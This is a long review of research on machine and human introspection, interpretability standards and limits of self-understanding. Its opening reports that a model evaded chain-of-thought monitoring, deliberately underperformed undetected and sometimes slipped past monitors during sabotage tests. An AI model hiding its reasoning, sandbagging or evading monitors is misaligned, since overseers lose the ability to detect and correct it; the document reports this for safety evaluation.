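Developers also use chains of thought to watch for dangerous behaviour. This requires the reasoning to be informative, but not to be a complete account of what caused the answer. Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

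OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and it reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, a company has an interest in presenting its product as safe, so its admission that monitoring has become harder is more persuasive than its reassurances.

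A person told to keep a plan secret while thinking aloud could probably do it too, and nobody would call this confabulation or poor self-knowledge. The Astra result is a reason to distrust the model's written reasoning when it might have something to hide, but it isn't evidence about whether the model can give a true account of its behaviour.

Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, in which a model can pass information through the same layers several times before it produces a word. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning became completely opaque to humans.

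### Whether a model knows more than an observer

For people, the best test of introspection was whether they could describe the causes of their choices better than an observer could. Researchers have given models several versions of this test. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, for example whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the examples did not contain. But the first model failed at more complex tasks.

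People choosing homes also did better than their observers. The model's observer was probably harder to beat, because it had learned from a large set of examples made for the purpose, while each human observer saw 100 choices. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the first model might have run through the answer it would give and then described it. Similarly, a person asked whether they would take a job in another city may imagine the offer and see how they react, and we usually accept the result as self-knowledge.

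Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can report how much weight they give to each factor in a decision. They trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between homes, loans or holidays using randomly drawn weights. A model might learn, for example, to give natural light twice as much weight as quiet surroundings, without ever seeing those weights stated. The models could then report their weights fairly accurately, and further training in reporting made their reports more accurate.

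Random preference weights avoid a problem in human studies. If someone correctly says that size matters most to them in a home, they may only be repeating what most people prefer. A model can't accurately report random weights by repeating common opinion. Nobody can give a person random preferences, so no human study is strictly equivalent. The nearest is the study of choices between homes, where people's reports were also fairly accurate. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring each decision. Morris and colleagues were similarly cautious about people, so the two groups held their subjects to much the same standard.

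Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can introspect on its knowledge of language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they compared a model's answers about which sentences are grammatical with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences. If the model could introspect, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's. The answers showed no such advantage.

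Linguists often treat a native speaker's judgements as evidence of the grammar in the speaker's head, but they can't check those judgements against probabilities taken from the speaker's brain. Two people from the same town might agree about so many sentences that one person's judgements would fit the other's grammar as well as their own. They could then fail Song's test, but few linguists would conclude that they had no access to their own knowledge of English.

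In a second study, Song and colleagues examined a claim about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan had reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its temperature, which they counted as a modest kind of introspection. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature, whatever the real setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted the temperature of other models.

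This matches Nisbett and Bellows's finding that observers guessed as accurately as participants did. On Carruthers's theory of human self-knowledge, the model's guess would count as self-interpretation, though a poor example of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Much the same could be said of people's knowledge of why they act.

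### Injected thoughts

Researchers can also put something into a model and see whether it reports it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study by an Anthropic researcher that first appeared in 2025, did this in four steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its internal activity just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents dust.
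3. Explain to the model that researchers may inject thoughts, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the pattern to the model's activity while it answers.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20 per cent of the time. To pass, it had to report an injected thought before writing the word for it, and identify the thought correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Because an injection might simply make a model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey also injected patterns during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it still answered no.

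In one odd failure, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Its successful reports also contained details the experiment could not check, such as how artificial the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that these may be confabulated.

The nearest human equivalent is brain surgery on patients who are awake. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported that electrically stimulating one brain area made patients want to move, and that stronger stimulation made some of them believe they had moved when they had not. Stimulating another area moved patients' limbs, but they denied having moved. These patients sincerely reported a state that the surgeon had caused. Nobody asked them to tell intentions caused by stimulation from their own, so there is no human score to compare with the 20 per cent.

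In another experiment, similar to the one with the swapped photographs, Lindsey inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before that answer, it accepted the word as intended. The model's usual rejection of the word doesn't show that it was more careful than the people, who accepted most of the swapped photographs, because a word that makes no sense is much easier to disown than a face that looks rather like the one you picked.

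Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect the injection itself. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activity" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could answer correctly by detecting anything odd. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without an injection. Four open-weight models often reported an injection on those trials, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot access those models' internal activity.

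*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raises the related objection that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify it. Some of Lindsey's results fit this. Random patterns occasionally led the model to report a thought, but the words it named had no discernible connection with the patterns. The objection is less convincing for the 20 per cent, since those answers had to name the right concept.

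For introspection in the strong sense, Singh and colleagues also require that a model represent its own states as states, not just react to them. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeds a threshold. The program would be reliable but would not be monitoring itself in any interesting sense. This is a good argument against inferring too much from correct reports, and they acknowledge that researchers studying animals and people had to face it too.

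Still, the condition sets a very high standard. If Carruthers is right, people have no dedicated faculty for inspecting their beliefs and intentions, so they fail it too. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the evidence for models is insufficient, which is fair. To conclude that models lack something people have, a reader would also need evidence that people meet the condition, such as data on how many can tell a thought caused by an electrode from one caused by a suggestion.

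Studying the model's internals can answer part of the objection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that affect whether a model reports an injected state and where in the text it says the injection occurred. The reports therefore depend on the injected state, not on anything the model has already written. But a sophisticated alarm could presumably also report where the anomaly was.

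### Which internal states a model can report

People can put only a small part of what their brains are doing into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar division in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts, to separate what the model is generally able to say from what it happens to be about to say.

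To test whether these patterns control the model's reports, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby. They then split the full activity that represents a concept into a part made up of these reportable patterns and a remainder. The reportable part made up only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in that activity, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. An equally large change to the remainder did so in only 5 per cent.

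A model can use information that it is not ready to report. In one test, a passage led up to an adjective, and the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear among the patterns inside the model that it could report. It appeared there only when the researchers asked for the part of speech. People also speak grammatically without thinking about the rules. Another result matches the well-known finding that people think of a white bear more often if someone tells them not to. When the researchers told the model to ignore a concept, the concept's pattern appeared more often than with no instruction, though less often than when they told the model to concentrate on it.

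This might explain the false account of 36 + 59, if the two routes lie outside the reportable part, but that account came from a different model and nobody seems to have checked. The limit cannot apply to all arithmetic, because when Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared among the reportable patterns.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this reportable part to the information that people can consciously access, and take no position on whether the model has experiences. Neuroscientists can record brain activity while people report what they see, but they cannot swap "soccer" for "rugby" in someone's brain without changing anything else. So the evidence that these particular states control reports is more direct for the model than for people.

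### Checks that are possible only on machines

Researchers can check a model's account of its behaviour in ways they can't check a person's. They can compare the account with the model's internal activity, as in the addition example. They can also run the same model twice from the same starting point and change only the hint. Nisbett and Wilson could not do this with shoppers choosing stockings, because a shopper would remember her first choice, so they had to infer the effect of position from the choices of a whole group. With a model, researchers can measure the hint's effect on one subject answering one question, so they will also catch false accounts that would go unnoticed in a person.

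People's accounts of their own reasoning are checked less often than language models' accounts, so comparing the known errors in each will exaggerate the difference in error rates. A person who says they carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 may be right or wrong, and we normally have no way to find out. A language model's mistake in describing how it did the same sum is on record because someone spent hours tracing the calculation.

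Researchers can also train a model to describe itself more accurately, as Plunkett and colleagues did. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report simple internal signals and uses interventions to encourage reports that depend on those signals. Without such precautions, a model might learn to produce the right report from some other clue. Petitmengin's interviewer coached people in a similar way but had no comparable safeguard. The paper also proposes training a separate model to predict the first model's reports and checking whether it does just as well as the first.

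## What counts as understanding a neural network, and a brain

Many people who study neural networks say they barely understand them, even though researchers can inspect and alter a language model far more freely than a living brain. Neuroscientists, by contrast, often explain what a brain cell does by describing what it responds to. Either neuroscientists know more, or the two fields have different standards for understanding.

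### Five demands on an explanation

Suppose an engineer at the bank claims that a certain group of artificial neurons registers how steady an applicant's income is, and that this is why the baker got the higher score. Researchers call a part of a network that carries out some behaviour a circuit. A critic could demand five things of the engineer's explanation:

1. People who have it can predict the network's outputs better than people who don't.
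2. It is faithful, so altering the parts it calls important really does change the output.
3. It is complete, leaving out nothing that contributes much to the behaviour.
4. It survives intervention. Removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and keeping only the circuit preserves it.
5. No rival explanation fits the evidence equally well.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, proposes ways to measure the first four. For intervention, let $M$ be the average number of points by which the network scores a steady income above an unsteady one. Then

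$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without circuit}}}{M_{\text{whole network}}} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit alone}}}{M_{\text{whole network}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 40 points in the whole network. It falls to 10 when the engineer replaces the circuit's activity with average values, and to 28 when only the circuit works normally. Necessity is then 0.75 and sufficiency 0.70, so the circuit produces much of the gap, but other parts of the network contribute too. This would be typical, since the survey reports that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. The survey also measures specificity, which is the circuit's effect on this behaviour as a share of its total effect on this behaviour and others chosen for comparison.

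Instead of the fifth demand, the survey requires stability, meaning that researchers should find the same explanation after a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the prompt. Current methods often fail to meet even this requirement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that different but equivalent examples of a concept can produce a substantially different circuit.

### From Dallas to Austin

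*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, also contains a good example of an explanation that survives intervention. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

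The model's neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, in which 30 million "features" replace most of the original machinery. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later ones, discarded the weak links and grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The features for Dallas also favour "Austin" directly, without the Texas step.

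The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers then tested its account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. They also found the features for California in a sentence about Oakland and activated them in place of the Texas features. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. In some similar swaps, with places that were not US states, they had to activate the new features more strongly.

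The explanation therefore does well on intervention. It does badly on the survey's measure of prediction, because anyone who knows American geography would predict "Austin" without it. But it does help someone predict the effect of the swap, since a person who thought the model had memorised "Austin" would not expect "Sacramento".

The explanation is also far from complete. The replacement model copies the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, without explaining it. The researchers also found a feature that makes the model less likely to output "Austin" just when "Austin" is the likely answer, and they are unsure what it is for. The way they carried out the interventions guaranteed that some of their checks on internal activity would agree with the diagram, so they rely mainly on changes in the model's answers.

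Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They chose their published examples from these successes. They used their own judgement of what was satisfying, rather than a score on the five demands, so another team might have put the figure higher or lower.

### Many explanations of one small network

The Dallas experiment compared two explanations, but others might have fitted just as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigated how many explanations can fit, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check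 whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answers, through different intermediate steps.

The researchers first looked for circuits that could compute XOR without the rest of the network. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and each had on average about 536 possible interpretations as a series of logical steps. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each. A match counted as perfect if changing those neurons always had the effect on the output that it would have if the network computed XOR that way. They found perfect matches for both, 159 in all. This second result is more troubling because the test closely resembles replacing Texas with California.

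One objection is that a circuit that can compute XOR by itself may not be the one the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues accept that stricter criteria might help, such as having to justify leaving parts out. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training networks on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that a large model trained on many tasks might have fewer of them. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Nobody can search a language model this way, so it remains unknown which effect is stronger there.

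Researchers have also had to replace careful explanations of particular networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of small networks that learn group operations, the mathematics of combining symmetries. One team explained in 2023 how they do this, another argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and offered an account that covered them. This is normal in science, but it means an explanation can pass many tests and still need revision.

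Whether rival explanations matter depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise use whichever explanation works. But someone who claims to know how the network reached its answer needs to rule out the other explanations.

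In 2026 the field still has no agreed way of scoring explanations, and researchers disagree about whether a network's behaviour must have one correct explanation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on basic concepts. Some researchers have lowered their ambitions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now tests its methods on practical tasks related to safety. He cited work at Anthropic in which a simple way of steering a model's activity worked better than complex methods.

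### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Neuroscientists can seldom check an explanation against a known answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the field's methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, are connected, so a computer could simulate all of them. Jonas and Kording treated starting up each of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as a behaviour of the chip.

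An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers, and then fetches the next. The engineer could then explain the addition in terms of logic gates, and the gates in terms of transistors. None of the neuroscientific analyses produced such an explanation.

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
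| Wiring | Groups of transistors with similar connections, like types of brain cell | What the groups compute, and that the chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games and others stopped only some | That transistors do simple jobs such as adding, and none is specific to a game |
| Responses of single transistors | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen | That the five examples shown had no direct role in setting that brightness |
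| Activity across many transistors | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination across the group | What the coordinated activity achieves |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | That the rhythms are by-products of the computing |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences between parts of the chip | Other real influences, and it linked two parts that work independently |
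| Summarising all activity in six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

Removing transistors gave the most misleading result. Suppose *Donkey Kong* fails to start without a certain transistor, while the other two games start normally. If those two games are the comparison, this "Donkey Kong transistor" scores perfectly on both necessity and specificity. It fails on sufficiency, since one transistor cannot run a game, and testing a program that only added numbers might have revealed what the transistor actually does. The formulas used for networks could therefore be equally misleading if researchers chose their comparison behaviours badly.

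Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors. Neurons are noisier than transistors and have far more inputs, and the methods may work better on brains if brain regions are more specialised than parts of a chip. They also think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, because starting a game uses many functions at once. The experiment shows that these methods can produce the kinds of results neuroscientists publish without anyone learning how the system works, but it doesn't show that findings about brains are false.

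The idea behind the experiment appeared earlier in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, which describes a fictional neuropsychologist who tests computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, but still doesn't know how a computer works.

### A cell for a place and a feature for Texas

Explanations of place cells are among the best known in neuroscience. These cells, in a part of the brain called the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported them in rats in 1971, and O'Keefe shared a Nobel Prize in 2014 with the discoverers of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across an area. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes place cells as "believed to encode an animal's location". The transistors that responded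 to brightness show that a unit's responses alone do not justify concluding that it encodes what it responds to.

Neuroscientists also have other evidence about place cells. The cells change their preferred spots when the surroundings change enough, and damage to the hippocampus makes it harder for rats to find their way. In 2020, Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues used light to activate chosen place cells in mice running through a virtual corridor. When they activated cells for the place where the mice usually got a reward, the mice tended to behave as if they were there. This experiment is similar to replacing Texas with California, but it came almost fifty years after the discovery of place cells, long after most neuroscientists had accepted that the cells represent places.

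Neural network researchers used to accept similar evidence. In the mid-2010s, they inspected single neurons in language-processing networks and reported some that kept track of quotation marks or brackets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a feature can have a clear meaning to people without affecting the model's later computation. A researcher who claims that a feature represents Texas is therefore now expected to alter it and check how the model's behaviour changes.

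Neuroscientists also face the problem of rival explanations. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* describes artificial networks that develop units resembling place cells when trained to encode what an animal senses. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* develops similar units when trained to track its position. If different kinds of training can produce such similar units, the resemblance alone cannot show why brains have place cells.

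Some neuroscientists now judge models by how well they predict recorded brain activity, but accurate predictions don't establish what would happen if someone intervened. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. A patient's headaches might predict that the drug is working, because it causes both the headaches and the relief, but curing the headaches would not bring back the disease's symptoms. The essay also says that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because researchers have to silence them in different combinations. A network of only 300 neurons has about $10^{90}$ combinations. According to the essay, machine-learning researchers have recognised such limits, but neuroscientists have hardly begun to discuss them.

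### Familiar minds or readable parts

Network researchers therefore seem to apply a stricter standard, at least to claims about what a single unit does. The familiarity of human minds does not seem to explain the difference. If it made people accept weaker explanations of brains, neuroscientists should be most lenient about people and stricter about less familiar animals. But the evidence for place cells came first from rats, and researchers have long drawn similar conclusions from the responses of single cells in cats, monkeys and flies.

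Familiarity may still affect which explanations occur to researchers. Someone who watches a rat in a maze can see that it is finding its way, so "place" is an obvious label for a cell that fires in one corner. But network researchers also use familiar labels, such as "Texas". Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which neuroscientists would be given the same evidence about a brain cell and an artificial unit and asked whether each represents a place.

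Researchers may also hold explanations of networks to a stricter standard because they can read and alter every part of a network. If so, we would expect neuroscientists to demand more as their tools improve. The experiment on mice fits this prediction, because researchers could run it only once they had learned to activate chosen cells with light.

Easy access to a neural network's internals did not by itself make researchers demand strict tests of explanations. They could already read and alter every weight in 2015, yet they were often content to point to a neuron whose activity tracked quotation marks. They seem to have become stricter after tests, which access made easy to run, showed that some persuasive explanations were wrong.

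The two fields also use their explanations differently. Some network researchers want to show that a model is safe. In the survey's hypothetical example, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. The team would need a complete explanation to rule one out, because the circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. A neuroscientist describing place cells doesn't need a complete explanation, because they aren't claiming that anything is absent from the rest of the brain.

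Artificial networks are easier to experiment on than brains, which is a fair reason to ask network researchers for more experiments but not to accept a neuroscientist's claim on weaker evidence. Neuroscientists can't be blamed for not doing an impossible experiment, but the remaining evidence is no stronger because the experiment is impossible. Someone who accepts that a brain cell represents a place only because it fires there, but rejects the same claim about an artificial unit on the same evidence, is applying a double standard unless they can name a relevant difference. For place cells they can, because other experiments support the claim, but many findings about less-studied brain cells have no such support.

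### Understanding the training instead of the weights

All five demands concern a finished network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest understanding how the network came about instead. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the network's architecture (how its parts are arranged), its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule (how the weights change after each example). Students can learn what each of these does, but nobody can explain in comparable detail how the trained network's millions of weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

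Their argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. A player who follows three rules will never lose at noughts and crosses, although there are 255,168 possible games. No short list of rules produces excellent play at Go, and any list leaves out much that would improve play. Recognising objects is probably similar, because the world contains so many particular facts. People know, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. A network that uses such facts has to store them in its weights, so a short description of the weights would leave out most of the facts.

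Lillicrap and Kording think the same is probably true of brains, and advise neuroscientists to ask how a brain learns to work rather than how it works. The human genome contains at most about 6 billion bits, and much of it is repetitive, so the rules for building a brain may be far simpler than the brain that results.

Some finished systems do have short descriptions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose wiring is so regular that six numbers are enough to describe its activity at any moment. Lillicrap and Kording also expect good models of simple functions, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. The Dallas circuit, found six years after they wrote, shows that researchers can explain part of what a much larger network does with a single prompt. But that explanation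 falls well short of Lillicrap and Kording's test for a useful description, which is that someone could use it to program a capable network without training.

Someone who knows the recipe but not the circuit can explain why the bank's network generally favours people who resemble past borrowers who repaid. But two networks trained by the same recipe may score the decorator differently, because training usually starts from random weights. To explain why the baker got the loan and the decorator didn't, the bank still has to examine the network that scored them, or change the decorator's file and see how his score changes.

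## Whether humans can fully understand their own cognition

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone could make much use of a compact description of a working brain. Some philosophers and scientists have gone further and argued that people could never fully understand their own minds, however long they studied them. But "fully understand" can mean several things, and most of the arguments concern only some of them. In the case of the loan officer who picked the baker, we could ask:

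- Do we want general principles, such as how people weigh risks, or every detail of what the officer's neurons did that morning?
- Does one person have to understand the choice alone, or is it enough if a scientific community does, with instruments and computers?
- Is it enough to predict what the officer will do, or must we also be able to follow how the choice came about?

People's errors about their own reasons don't settle any of these questions, because a scientist might find a cause that the officer cannot report.

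### A classifier more complex than what it classifies

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), thought that people can explain the principle on which the mind works, and he tried to do so in the book. He denied that they could ever explain its workings in detail. He compares waves, whose mechanism we may know perfectly well without being able to predict the shape of a particular wave on the ocean. With waves the obstacle is practical, but he thought that for the mind it is absolute. His argument has three premises:

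1. To explain something, a brain has to build a model of it by classifying its parts and how they would behave in various situations.
2. Anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies.
3. Nothing is more complex than itself.
4. Therefore, a brain cannot explain its own workings in full detail.

Lewis (2017) calls this argument computational because it depends on the explainer's capacity and not on any special property that emerges in minds.

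Hayek supports the second premise by counting. Suppose that each object either has or lacks each of ten properties. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, so a machine that responds differently to each one needs 1,024 responses, although no object has more than ten of the properties. His simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine needs a different response for each of many lengths.

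Hayek's argument compares two different quantities, the properties of the object and the responses of the machine. Like the objects it sorts, the sorting machine has only one length, so a large enough machine of the same design could sort it. Explaining how it works is also easy, because "measure the object and drop it in the bin with that number" covers a thousand lengths as well as ten. The argument would succeed only if explaining a machine meant listing all its responses, and a rule that generates them makes the list unnecessary. Nobody knows how far a brain's responses could be compressed into such rules. Lillicrap and Kording expect not very far, but this is a conjecture, and Hayek's counting doesn't establish it.

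Another of Hayek's examples is a calculator that can show no number above 999,999,999. It can perform many more operations than that, so he concludes that nobody could use it to work out how many there are. But if we count only additions of two different whole numbers whose sum fits on the display, there are exactly 250,000,000,000,000,000. The calculator could show this 18-digit number in two halves, which the user could write down.

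The conclusion also applies only to a brain working alone. Many brains with books and computers are together more complex than one brain, so the second premise does not rule out their explaining one. Hayek similarly thought it logically possible that people who knew only the principle could build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do.

Very likely, no single person could hold every detail of a brain in mind at once. But no single engineer knows every detail of an airliner either, and we don't usually conclude that airliners are beyond human understanding.

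### A program that prints its own text

Hayek even wrote that "the whole idea of the mind explaining itself is a logical contradiction". A theorem that the mathematician Stephen Kleene had proved in 1938, known as the recursion theorem, shows that a system can contain a complete description of itself without any contradiction. Take any computable procedure $f$ that works on the text of a program and a further input $y$. Then there is a program $e$ that carries out the procedure on its own text:

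$$\varphi_e(y) = f(e, y)$$

Here $\varphi_e(y)$ is the output of program $e$ for the input $y$. If $f$ simply returns the text it receives, $e$ prints itself. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program in `s`. The template has a gap, written `%r`, where its own text should go. The second line fills the gap with the template and prints the result, which is these same two lines. Because the program uses one stored text twice, as the template and as what fills the gap, it doesn't need to contain an endless series of smaller copies of itself.

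Printing a text is not the same as understanding it, but the theorem covers every computable $f$, so a program can also count its own commands or simulate itself step by step. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. His result rules out a single method that works for all programs, and is not specific to self-knowledge.

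Kleene's theorem therefore refutes the claim that no system can describe itself completely. It doesn't show that a human brain has room for a description of its own wiring. The program's text stays the same while it runs, but a person who learned a fact about their own brain would change that brain by remembering it.

### What an observer can know about its own state

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that includes the observer. Suppose a measuring device has two lamps, each on or off, and stands in a room with one other lamp. The device has four possible states, and the room, including the device, has eight. The device can record the room's state only in its own two lamps, so at least two states of the room must leave the device in the same state, and the device cannot distinguish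 them.

Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, gives the same reason for non-quantum systems: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole it belongs to. The theorem also holds for quantum systems, and it holds whether or not chance affects how the system changes.

Aerts argues in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* that an observer cannot perfectly observe even its own state. The proof resembles the liar paradox. Roughly, an observer that could test every yes-or-no fact about itself would have to test whether its answer to that same test is "no", and neither answer would be right. Svozil (2016) draws a similar conclusion in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* from Cantor's theorem that any set has more subsets than members. A system with three states has eight sets of states.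 If we count each set as a property, the system has too few states to express every property separately.

These results rule out complete knowledge of one's own present state. They leave open whether people can discover the general principles of cognition, because doing so doesn't require distinguishing every state of a brain. Breuer's theorem also doesn't prevent a neuroscientist from learning everything about the present state of the officer's brain, which the officer could not do, because the neuroscientist is outside the system being observed.

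Some limits of this kind also apply to scientific communities. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) contains a proof about "self-aware devices", its term for abstract systems that consider questions and answer them. If each device can consider only finitely many questions, no two of them can be fully intelligible to each other, in the paper's technical sense. That might limit two scientists who tried to know everything about each other, but it does not seem to prevent them both from studying a third person.

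### Porridge or prunes

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, published in the journal *Mind* in 1960, the British physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay makes an argument about prediction. His example is someone about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. He imagines an observer who knows every detail of the person's brain and has unlimited powers of calculation. If the observer says nothing, a correct prediction may be possible. But if the person hears the prediction, their brain is no longer in the state from which the observer calculated it. The observer would then have to allow for the effect of the prediction, and for the effect of allowing for it, and so on without end. MacKay credits the basic point to Karl Popper, who made it in 1950.

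The series need not go on for ever, however. The observer could work out what the person would do after hearing each of the two predictions, and there are only four possibilities:

| Choice after hearing "porridge" | Choice after hearing "prunes" | Prediction that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
| Prunes | Prunes | "Prunes" |
| Porridge | Prunes | Either |
| Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

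A prediction announced to a person can be correct unless that person always does the opposite of what is predicted. Similarly, Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster could in theory publish a correct election forecast by allowing for its effect on voters, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a large change in the vote.

MacKay is still right that choosers do not always have to accept a prediction about their own choice. The person in the third row will do whatever the observer announces, so "porridge" is closer to a suggestion than to a fact they would be wrong to doubt. But this concerns what people can accept about their choice before they make it. Afterwards, they can read the observer's notes like anyone else.

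Izolda Takács concludes from this line of argument that no physical agent can predict itself. That seems too strong, because people often predict their own behaviour correctly, for instance when they set an alarm and get up. Some self-predictions do defeat themselves, but this can also happen with a computer. A programmer could easily write a program that reads a prediction of its output and prints something else.

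### Gödel's theorem and the mind as a machine

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, has some arithmetical truth that is unprovable in it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that such a truth is true, and that the human mind is therefore not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. If they were right, nobody could fully explain human thought as computation, although some other kind of explanation might succeed.

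The standard objection is that the mathematician must know the system is consistent to know that the sentence is true. The mathematician may have no way to know this about a system that captured all of their own reasoning. A machine can also prove the weaker statement that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true, so the mathematician has no clear advantage.

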